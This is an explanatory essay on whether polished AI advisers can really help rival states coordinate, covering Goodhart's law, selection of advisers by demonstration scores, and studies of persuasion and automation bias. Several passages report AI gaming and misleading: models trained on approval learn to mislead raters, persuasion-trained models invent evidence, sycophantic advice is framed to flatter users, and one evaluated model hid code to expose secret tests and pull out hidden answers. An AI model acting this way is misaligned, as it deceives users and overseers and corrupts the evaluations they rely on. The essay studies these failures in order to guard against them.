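# Mistaking polished AI advice for real coordination ability in governance planning

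## What governance plans expect AI advisers to do

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, treaties and company rules through which governments and developers try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the difficulty lies in getting rivals to act together. Two governments may both favour slower development but press on because neither trusts the other to slow down. Several researchers have proposed that AI systems could ease this problem. Such systems could help rivals find acceptable terms, estimate a policy's effects before anyone adopts it, and check whether each side keeps its promises.

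Such proposals depend on coordination ability, meaning the ability to help parties with differing interests reach, check and keep agreements that leave them better off. They also involve reliance, which means that a government lets a system's output settle or heavily shape a decision it would otherwise make by other means. Reliance can be slight, as when a minister skims an AI summary before making up her own mind, or heavy, as when a state shuts down a computing cluster because an AI system has certified that its rival did the same.

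### Three roles in one agreement

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the incentives in a race between two leading states to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They accept the two assumptions behind the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally and put survival first. From these assumptions they conclude that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of humans losing control of the systems, and of damage to liberal democracy. They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only for fear that the other will.

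A small example with invented payoffs shows why the distinction matters for AI advisers. Suppose one state values the four possible outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are better.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 1 |

If the other state holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. If the 3 were a 5, racing alone would beat mutual restraint and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would then be worth 1 + 4*p*, which exceeds 4*p* at every value of *p*. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the game, good evidence about the other side's conduct can be enough to turn a race into an agreement. If they are wrong, a treaty would also need penalties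 that change the payoffs.

An AI mediator is a system that helps parties in conflict find terms they can accept. Here it would draft the slowdown agreement, which would set a ceiling on the computing power a developer may use to train a single model, the exemptions, the notice each side must give, and the consequences of a breach. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most detailed public design. Each side has an AI delegate that reads the relevant documents, asks that side about its priorities, and negotiates through a neutral system run by a trusted third party. The neutral system can receive private information without passing it on, so a state could disclose the lowest ceiling it would accept without its rival learning the figure. Forethought concedes that impossibility theorems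 imply a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, unless the designers give up many deals that would have been good for everyone. The realistic aim is to make lying rarely worthwhile, or to make it hard to tell when lying would help.

An AI forecaster gives probabilities for future events. A ministry choosing between a strict ceiling and a loose one might ask how likely a laboratory in a third country is, under each, to train a larger model within eighteen months. In an essay on how AI may change the way people form beliefs, Forethought imagines forecasting and scenario planning "on tap" at the level of superforecasters, the people with the best scored records in forecasting tournaments. In the example above, a forecaster would mainly contribute an estimate of *p*.

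An AI verifier judges whether a party is keeping a rule, a commitment or a treaty. For the two states, it would search a laboratory's training records for any run above the ceiling and report the answer to the other side, while keeping the rest of the records secret. In the procedure Forethought describes, the two organisations jointly engage an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor reviews all the data of the organisation under inspection and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then sends both parties a report with its conclusions and how confident it is that it had full access and that nobody tried to distort the result. Afterwards the auditor's servers delete the data. Forethought considers this technologically difficult because the useful versions need certain kinds of very high reliability. It suggests modest early uses, such as legal audits, financial audits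 and supply-chain checks.

### The hopeful plans

Forethought argues that without better coordination tools, competitive pressure will push developers to go as fast as they can, increasing the risks for everyone. If coordination becomes much easier, the relevant actors can choose caution, provided that caution is the rational choice for the group. Forethought thinks that some such technology may be close to necessary for a safe transition. It lists six technologies, roughly from most to least achievable with present systems, starting with fast facilitation of group decisions and ending with confidential verification. Facilitation has a working precedent in the Habermas Machine, a 2024 AI mediator that drafts statements a divided group can endorse.

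The order is awkward for anyone who wants a treaty, since the two states in the example need verification most. On negotiation, Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes bargaining does not exist today, and that nobody has solved sycophancy, the tendency of an AI delegate to gratify its principal in the moment instead of serving his real interests. It proposes starting with low-stakes negotiations, such as setting an office thermostat, and learning from them. It also warns that the same tools could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup, and expects diplomats to adopt them more slowly than businesses.

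In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that AI advisers would counsel against an intelligence explosion if and only if it is dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate around their advice, provided three conditions hold. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration that might follow once AI systems can design better AI systems. The first condition is that people consult AI advisers and trust them. The second is that the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth. The third is that different advisers share enough of those methods for people to trust one another's advisers too.

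In one of Goldhaber's scenarios, each government has an incentive to sabotage its rivals' AI projects before any of them gains a decisive advantage, a standoff he compares to nuclear deterrence. Because every government consults a sound adviser and knows that the others do too, each understands the situation and the consequences of its moves. The advisers also recommend the hardware and institutions that let each side verify the other's restraint. Goldhaber does not want anyone to build advisers that campaign for this outcome, since deciding their answer in advance would destroy the trust on which the scheme depends.

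Goldhaber lists many doubts, and one bears directly on whether to rely on such a system. He assumes the advisers will produce good answers, but he fears that it may be too hard to validate them, and that many groups will advertise truthful AI while buyers cannot tell which claims are honest. A government could then have good advice available but no sound way to identify it. If the advisers' answers are not good, the government would also have no good advice to find.

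Raymond Douglas gave the broadest version of the hope in 2025, in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*. He reasons that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people bring it about themselves, the cause will be poor collective reasoning, poor coordination or badly steered institutions. Above some threshold of competence in these areas, he argues, a society could remove most of the catastrophic risks it creates for itself, and AI may supply the means to reach that threshold. Douglas suggests that this might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The approach is attractive partly because people can build useful tools now, without anyone's permission, and each improvement makes the next one easier.

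Douglas acknowledges that the threshold may be high, that some disagreements about values will survive any amount of good reasoning, and that adoption may be hardest in international coordination and democratic oversight. A commenter on the essay pointed out that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to transform coordination for the better, but that it made matters both better and worse. Douglas agreed that current models will do the same by default. He also suspected that ordinary people could get most of the benefit from 2025 models, while areas such as international coordination and the oversight of AI laboratories might need more capable ones. A mistaken belief that the capability has arrived would do the most harm in those areas.

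### Wei Dai's worry about lagging competence

All of these plans need AI systems to become good at strategy, and to some degree at philosophy, by the time the hard decisions come. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, doubts that they will. In 2026 Forethought interviewed him on whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. An AI treaty mediator needs both kinds of competence, because it has to make strategic judgments about which terms will survive a change of government or a technical surprise, and partly philosophical judgments about what counts as a fair division between unequal parties.

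His reasoning goes back to an earlier essay, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, in which he asked whether AI would overcome its problems with philosophy as it had with drawing human hands. Developers could fix hands because anybody can recognise a bad one, so feedback is quick, and because photographers can always take more pictures of hands. Philosophy has little high-quality training material and a great deal of unhelpful text that is also called philosophy. In February 2026, in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he extended the argument to high-level strategy, which shares with philosophy "sparse or absent feedback from reality" and a dependence on human evaluation.

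Dai thought strategic competence might be significantly easier to train than philosophical competence, because people have a clearer idea of the target and because it grows out of lower-level strategy that AI systems can already practise. He also proposed it as a route to safety, since strategically competent systems might see that building their own successors is too dangerous and help humans arrange a pause. He warned that this could backfire badly if the systems were not on humanity's side.

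Others think the lag may be small or absent. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, a 2025 essay, points to progress in software engineering and medical diagnosis and says it is unclear why strategic thinking would be fundamentally harder to automate. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that AI has quickly acquired one new skill after another, so the simplest extrapolation is that it will keep doing so, including in strategic planning. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism about philosophy: the subject needs no contact with the physical world, superintelligent systems could devise ways to make AI philosophically competent, and machines could plausibly imitate whatever lets humans know philosophical truths.

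These replies count against the claim that AI will never advise well on strategy. They count less against a claim about timing, which is what matters to someone choosing an adviser this year. AI systems may learn to give good strategic advice two years after they learn to write convincing strategy memos. Commenting on Dai's 2026 essay, Goldhaber expected strategic competence to track general capability fairly closely. But he thought the validation, auditing and institutions that would let people know whether to trust it would not come about by default.

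### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The timing problem comes from how people measure and train for a skill. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of decision-making agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The team wants skill, but height is easy to measure, and taller people do tend to play better. The proxy becomes unreliable when the team selects hard for height. Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about statistical regularities, holds that a proxy stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes the target of optimisation.

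Scott Garrabrant's online post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separated four mechanisms behind the law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave the standard account of them. The basketball team can illustrate each mechanism.

- In the *regressional* variant, selection on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, so the tallest applicant will usually not be the best player.
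- In the *extremal* variant, hard selection leads into a region where the old relationship fails, as with a person so tall that the medical condition behind his height makes running painful.
- In the *causal* variant, the person in charge acts on the proxy in a way that leaves the goal untouched, as a coach would by fitting the whole squad with thicker soles.
- In the *adversarial* variant, somebody with different aims manipulates the proxy, like an applicant who comes to the measuring room with lifts in his shoes.

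Some variants are easier for an evaluator to guard against than others. Someone who knows that height predicts skill only loosely can allow for that, and *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional variant as the easiest to beat. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the proxy works well on typical cases and then breaks sharply on extreme ones. An evaluator who tests a crisis adviser on ordinary disputes may find its advice sound every time and still learn little about how it would perform in a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

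Goodhart's law applies whenever developers train language models on human approval. They first train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then adjust the language model until it scores well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of the law's causal variant. Suppose informative answers are both better and longer. The reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and further training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper's experiments did not capture the adversarial variant because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and its numerical results may not carry over to stronger models.

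Length is a harmless example, and a careful reader would notice the padding. An adviser on treaties can acquire subtler habits, such as an even-handed tone, a concession for each party in every draft, or confident talk of the other side's motives. Raters tend to like these habits, and good mediators often have them. Heavy training on such ratings is likely to produce hollow advice, meaning advice that scores well on the proxies used to train or choose the adviser but does not improve decisions.

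### Why code is easier to check than a bargain

Some skills can be trained using a proxy so close to the goal that optimisation does little damage. A developer who trains a model to write software can run each program against a set of tests, learn within seconds whether it works, and repeat this millions of times without relying on anyone's impression of the code. A model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, but a developer who suspects this can check by writing new ones. Mathematics has a similar advantage where a problem has a known answer. In the podcast *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), Sholto Douglas of the AI company Anthropic said that researchers finally had a training method that gives expert-level reliability "given the right feedback loop", though at the time he thought it conclusively proven only in competitive programming and mathematics.

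Developers mostly lack quick, reliable feedback on whether bargaining advice worked. A treaty that looks excellent on signing may fail nine years later, too late to be useful in training. Rival states conclude few agreements of this kind, so there would be little to learn from even if the results came at once. Nobody observes what would have happened under terms the mediator did not propose. The parties keep their real minimum demands secret, often for decades, so an outsider cannot tell whether a better deal was available. When a treaty does break down, the cause may be an election or a war unrelated to the drafting. The feedback developers can collect quickly and in quantity is opinion, such as whether the participants liked the draft, whether a panel of experts found it balanced, and whether both sides signed.

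The gap differs between forecasting, verification and mediation. Anyone can score a forecast about the next few months once those months have passed, but a forecast of what a treaty will do over ten years takes ten years to score. Testers can plant violations in a set of records and see whether a verifier finds them, but a real violator will hide them with more effort and imagination. For mediation, Forethought suggests games with clear conditions for winning and failing. These games provide a signal, but they remove what makes diplomacy difficult, which is that nobody has written down the payoffs. Forethought sees the same weakness across tools meant to improve reasoning. Where people cannot easily say what counts as good, they may trust a tool too much or too little, and an early, imperfect system may keep its place because people already trust it.

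AI advisers can therefore become impressive before they are able to coordinate. Planners may miss the difference because most of their available measures assess how impressive the advice is. If they do, their plans will depend on a coordination ability that the advisers lack.

Reliance on a system is premature when it goes beyond what the evidence of the system's ability supports. The earlier payoffs give a rough idea of how much a state can lose this way. Suppose a polished verification report persuades a state to put *p* at 0.9 when the true value is 0.3. The state holds back and expects 3.6, but its average return is 1.2, and racing would have brought 1.6. Undue suspicion also lowers a state's return. If the true value is 0.8 and the state dismisses a sound verifier and races, it gets 2.6 where restraint would have brought 3.2, and it gives its rival a reason to race too.

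## Tracing how impressive advice gets taken for real ability

A polished verification report can mislead a state only after several people have made choices. A developer trains the system on a proxy. A buyer, or a manager at the laboratory, picks it over its competitors because it made the best impression. Somebody demonstrates it to officials, a department adopts it, and planners write policies that take its ability for granted. At each step, the people relying on the good impression know less about where it came from.

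Researchers have studied some of these steps more than others. They have run large experiments on training and persuasion, and smaller ones on how people treat automated advice. They have hardly studied whether planners make plans that depend on an ability the AI lacks.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this training makes a model right more often or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known correct results. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. They paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for each and doubling the pay for a correct verdict. Ten students with programming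 experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

After training, the readers approved 9.4 percentage points more answers when the reward model was trained on general user preferences, and 6.0 points more when it was trained on judgments on this task. The students approved 14.3 points more programs. Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups. The judges also became easier to fool. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. The later programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

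Other researchers have since found serious faults in the set-up. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model was never given the passage, so its scores could depend on little except how plausible an argument sounded. When the critics gave the full text to both the language model and the reward model, and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the gaming disappeared. With the newer model but the shortened text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They also accept the general claim that optimising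 for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The critique weakens the 2024 result as evidence about ordinary commercial training, but it is less reassuring about advice on treaties. Training improved accuracy once the judge could see the evidence. People who rate a treaty draft cannot see the rival's real minimum demands or what will happen over the next ten years, so they are in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the passage.

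An AI delegate that negotiates for a government would probably also learn to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined how learning to persuade affects a model, using games built from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model acted as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger one acted as juror, stating its probability of convicting after each of three messages. Nearly all of the prosecutor's reward came from how far that probability moved. Against a stubborn juror who began at 10%, one prosecutor model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, while its invented evidence rose from about one claim per game to more than six.

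The habit carried over to games outside the training, where the models played estate agents or nutritionists. The models also became worse at recognising that the evidence did not support their inventions, even when the researchers asked them outside the courtroom role. A developer who checks for hollow advice by questioning the adviser may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer. Honest techniques such as logical argument also persuaded the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

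These were small models, and both the juror and the auditor that counted the fabrications were AI systems. A commercial developer would normally add safeguards. The best compromise Wei and colleagues found combined instructions on acceptable techniques, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct. A developer can apply such a penalty to a fabricated fact because someone can look it up, but nobody can look up whether a proposed concession was unwise. Developers can stop the process at this step wherever they can reward the truth directly, which is hardest in mediation.

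### Choosing the system that scores highest

Selecting systems by their demonstrations can exaggerate their ability, even if no developer trains for charm. Let a system's demonstration score *s* be the sum of its ability, meaning how much it would improve real decisions, and its polish, meaning everything else that impresses judges. Suppose the two are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0, with variance 1 for ability and *v* for polish. Ability then accounts for a share 1/(1 + *v*) of the variance in scores, so the expected ability of a system that scores *s* is *s*/(1 + *v*).

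A score of 3 implies an expected ability of 2.4 if polish varies little between systems, say *v* = 0.25, but only 0.6 if it varies a lot, say *v* = 4. The buyer is also less certain about ability when polish varies more. The variance that remains after seeing the score is *v*/(1 + *v*), which gives a standard deviation of 0.45 when *v* = 0.25 and 0.89 when *v* = 4. In the latter case, a system that scores 3 has about a one in four chance of being worse than average.

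The exaggeration grows with the number of systems compared. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With *v* = 4, the winner among ten systems has an average score of 3.44, of which 0.69 is ability and 2.75 is polish. The winner among a hundred averages 5.61, of which 1.12 is ability and 4.49 is polish. A buyer who compares a hundred systems instead of ten does get a better one on average, but the polish in the winning score grows by much more than the ability does.

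Under these assumptions, the top scorer is still the best bet, and a department that needs an adviser should choose it. Officials go wrong when they then use its score to decide how heavily to rely on it.

The assumption that ability and polish are independent matters most. They may rise together, since a more capable model both reasons and writes better. They may also be negatively correlated, because candid advice includes doubts and unwelcome conclusions, and judges may mark it down for them. If the correlation is *r*, the expected ability at score *s* becomes *s*(1 + *r*√*v*)/(1 + *v* + 2*r*√*v*). With *v* = 4, this gives the following values.

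| Correlation between ability and polish | Expected ability at a score of 3 | Expected ability of the top scorer among ten |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

At a correlation of −0.5 between polish and ability, the scores carry no information about ability, and the winner is on average no better than a system chosen at random. A positive correlation helps, but even at 0.5 most of a high score is polish. The bell curve is also an optimistic assumption, because it makes extreme polish almost impossible. If extreme polish does sometimes occur, a score of 10 can indicate less ability than a score of 3, which would be the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

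A buyer cannot work out *v* from the scores alone, because a spread of scores looks the same whether it comes from ability or polish. To learn it, the buyer has to compare demonstration scores with later results. If systems that scored one point higher are only a fifth of a point better in use, then *v* is 4. Buyers can collect such results for forecasters within months, but almost nobody has them for mediators.

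### How much of a good impression is polish

Experiments on political persuasion give a rough idea of how well a listener's impression tracks accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The team checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and rated 81% accurate. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims, whatever rhetorical technique they used.

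The team trained a reward model to predict which reply would persuade a listener most, and had it choose among at least twelve candidates at each turn. This is the contest from the calculation above, applied to a single reply. On open models, choosing this way raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Other methods reduced accuracy more. When the team told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making more claims.

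*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, the systems lost their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of false claims a persuader made correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

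For audiences like these, a good impression is weak evidence of accuracy, so a buyer who judges by conversation should assume that *v* is large. Unlike survey participants, though, officials have staff, time and colleagues who disagree with them. The impression also fades. When the team contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A slow procurement might therefore outlast the initial enthusiasm, but a quick one would produce a contract before it faded.

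Newer systems may be improving on this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of them scored above the accuracy threshold. This result covers one model at one time and does not contradict the earlier finding. If other models follow the same pattern, polish and factual accuracy will have begun to rise together, and a good impression will be better evidence of accuracy. But accurate claims do not guarantee good advice, since a memo on a rival's intentions can be true in every sentence and still end with a bad recommendation.

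### Demonstrating the system to officials

A minister usually sees only a few worked examples of a system's advice and one or two test results. A supplier who chooses the examples can make almost any system look good. A system that gives sound advice in one dispute out of five will produce about six good answers in thirty attempts, enough for a half-hour presentation. Officials can prevent this kind of selection by choosing the disputes themselves after the supplier has stopped changing the system.

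Even an honest, independent test can leave a lot of room for interpretation. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its set of software tasks. METR's headline measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

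| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range in which the tasks are reliable |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and a supplier's slide would probably show only one of them. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Even the lowest figure could understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task properly. METR added that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. It said the review had changed none of its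 conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

All this happened in software, where checking is easiest because someone could read the submitted code and see that the model had cheated. Nobody has an equivalent way to spot that an adviser won over a panel of diplomats by flattering each of them.

Officials can also mislead themselves without a supplier's help. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants each worked through ten of thirty decision tasks, which included dividing a portfolio, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. The AI model framed its advice to favour what the participant was already inclined to do. An official who tries out an adviser on a question she has already settled will therefore probably find it perceptive, although such framing does not prove that people then choose worse. She would learn more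 by having two colleagues with opposite views ask it the same question and comparing the answers.

### Deferring to a system already in use

Once a department has adopted a system, its staff should still be able to catch bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, can make this harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in aviation and monitoring tasks, this bias leads people to miss problems the system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. The report also cites evidence from AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and says the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the decision.

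The most direct test on civil servants, *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), found that people followed a prediction from an algorithm no more closely than the same prediction from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm's role in wrongful accusations of childcare-benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually wary. The experiments also predate modern chatbots, which give fluent reasons for their advice.

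Later experiments are less comforting. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people corrected fewer AI errors when they had to type in the right value, and that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Neither a bonus payment nor the accuracy of the system's early suggestions meaningfully changed how well people did.

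These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments make different comparisons. The Dutch civil servants trusted an algorithm about as much as an expert. This is not reassuring if the expert earned that trust over a career and the algorithm has only impressed people in a meeting. Beck and colleagues' result on early accuracy is the most worrying for governance, because it suggests that reviewers do not naturally adjust their vigilance to how well a system has been performing. However, all of the experiments concern small, repeated judgments, and negotiators who spend a year on one treaty against hostile lawyers may behave quite differently.

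A department can check with fairly little effort whether its officials are deferring to AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends random audits of how officials respond to AI recommendations, for example to catch a reviewer who approves cases faster than anyone could check them. The findings on typing suggest another simple measure, making it as easy to reject a recommendation as to accept it.

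### What three government cases show

Governments have already accepted flawed work that involved AI. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of the A$440,000 it had charged an Australian government department to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that do not exist and quoted an invented passage from a court judgment. The department published the report in July, and a university researcher, Chris Rudge, noticed the errors. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

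In January 2026 Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, told a British parliamentary committee that Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had produced a false item in his force's intelligence on supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The item described a match against West Ham that never took place. The force had given the intelligence to a local safety group, which then barred the club's supporters from a match in Birmingham. An official inspection found confirmation bias in the force's work, with officers favouring evidence for a ban they already supported.

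The third case is much less certain. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on countries it accused of unfair trade imbalances. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, calls many of the numbers "bizarre and often nonsensical". Commentators noticed at the time that popular chatbots proposed a formula much like the administration's when asked for an easy way to set such tariffs. The formula divides a trade deficit by imports, and an official could easily have thought of it without help, so the resemblance doesn't prove who wrote it.

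None of these cases shows strategic reliance. Deloitte's staff drafted carelessly, and the department trusted Deloitte because of a reputation that had nothing to do with AI. In the police case, a false claim supported a view officers already held, and Copilot did not advise anyone to ban the supporters. No official in these cases had watched a system perform well and concluded that it could judge a conflict.

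The cases show how far fluent text can travel through an institution before anyone checks it, even when a library search would expose it. Officials who miss an imaginary court ruling will not necessarily miss bad bargaining advice, because a treaty draft attracts far more scrutiny than a footnote. However, the public record leans towards fabricated sources, because a journalist can prove in an afternoon that a paper does not exist. Bad strategic advice leaves no such trace, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how common it is.

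### Planning as if the ability had arrived

The evidence for the final step is weakest. Most plans for using AI advisers state their conditions openly. Goldhaber's scheme works only if the advisers deserve trust, and Forethought wants to begin with office thermostats. The danger is that people will repeat the plans without the conditions. For example, someone could read a briefing that says "AI verification could make a pause enforceable, if its reliability improves" and leave out the last clause when summarizing it for a cabinet meeting.

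Budgets can then make the assumption hard to reverse. A ministry that expects AI verification by 2029 has little reason to train human inspectors in 2027. By 2029 it will have no inspectors and will be inclined to accept whatever the system can offer. Planners can prevent this by writing down what they will do if the system fails its tests and funding that alternative in advance.

A ministry will end up relying on an adviser that lacks real coordination ability only if five things all go wrong. If each went wrong in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all five would do so in only 17%, so any one ministry has good reason not to assume the worst about its own adviser. The steps are probably not independent, however, because the habits that win over paid raters are likely to win over officials as well. Many institutions will also be choosing advisers at once. If twenty ministries each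 face a 17% risk, the chance that at least one relies on such an adviser is above 95%, and in an agreement between rivals one such ministry can be enough. On the other hand, halving the risk at any single step halves the risk for the whole chain.

### Two risks, seen from inside an institution

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes what could happen at the end of the chain, when AI systems do much of the work of building tools that help people work out what is true. Forethought expects these tools to become powerful quickly for anyone with enough computing power, and the hard part will then be making sure that people trust the right ones. It sees the two biggest risks as *epistemic misalignment*, where powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone detecting it, and *trust lock-in*, the earlier worry about a tool that keeps its place only because people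 already trust it.

In a ministry, epistemic misalignment would look like good service. Memos would arrive quickly and read well, and ministers would feel better informed. In a negotiation, both delegations would praise the AI mediator's drafts. If the agreement failed some years later, people could blame an election or a change of leadership. Officials might notice that the AI adviser almost never told them anything unwelcome, or that nobody could name a decision it had got wrong.

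In a laboratory, this problem would look like progress. Users would prefer each new version to the last, and the staff who spot-checked its advice would agree with them. Wen and colleagues point out that developers are human too, so whatever misleads the raters can also mislead the developers. Human judgment also becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over research, so a laboratory will be tempted to let AI systems judge other AI systems. Forethought warns of a regress in which small errors in the first judges may grow as the process continues.

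Trust lock-in can happen without deception or a bad tool. Forethought thinks the more likely version involves an early, mediocre tool whose commercial incentives lead it to promote itself and disparage its rivals. In a ministry, staff would be used to the tool's format and old files would cite its assessments, so a new tool would look unreliable if it disagreed. A laboratory could lock itself in by using an old model's judgments as the standard for grading new ones. The public may also become locked in, because early systems shape how users expect an AI to behave and therefore what they will pay for.

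Remedying epistemic misalignment requires some outside signal of truth, which is why Forethought worries about it least in forecasting and most in conceptual research. Remedying trust lock-in requires competing tools whose workings outsiders can audit, so that inspection can settle disputes over which tool deserves trust. Institutions have adapted to new sources of information before, but Forethought points out that they adapt at human speed, while AI changes what they must adapt to much faster.

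Forethought does not conclude that careful people should hold back, because some tool will have the advantage of coming first anyway, and if everyone who worries about lock-in stays out, people who don't worry about it will build that tool.

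## Deciding how much evidence a given use needs

When a supplier offers a ministry an AI adviser, the ministry needs a claim about one use of that system, specific enough for a test to refute. It learns little by asking whether AI will help states coordinate, because no result could show that it won't. If an agreement collapses, a believer can still say that the system helped a little or that the next version will help more.

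### Writing a claim that can fail

A reliance claim has five parts: the decision at issue, the system's task in it, the procedure the system would replace, the loss if its advice is polished but unsound, and the fallback if the ministry stops using it. The US Food and Drug Administration has proposed something similar for drug companies that support an application with a model's output. Under its non-binding draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a company would first state the question the model will answer, then its "context of use", which covers the model's exact role and any other evidence that bears on the same question.

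The table sets out two claims about the slowdown agreement between rival states, with invented figures.

| | AI forecaster | AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to propose a strict or a loose ceiling on training | Whether to go on holding back for another three months |
| System's task | Estimate, for each ceiling, the chance that an outside laboratory trains a larger model within eighteen months | Search the rival laboratory's records and report any training run above the ceiling |
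| Procedure it would replace | A panel of analysts, who pick the better ceiling 70 times in 100 | Human inspectors, who catch 92 of every 100 serious breaches |
| Result if the system is sound | 80 good choices in 100 | 96 breaches caught in 100 |
| Result if its advice is hollow | 50 good choices in 100, no better than a coin toss | 16 breaches caught in 100, because the rival learns where the system does not look |
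| Loss if its advice is hollow | 20 more bad choices in 100 | 76 more missed breaches in 100 |
| Fallback | The analysts keep making their own estimates, and the ministry reviews the ceiling after a year | The inspectors stay on the payroll and can return within thirty days |

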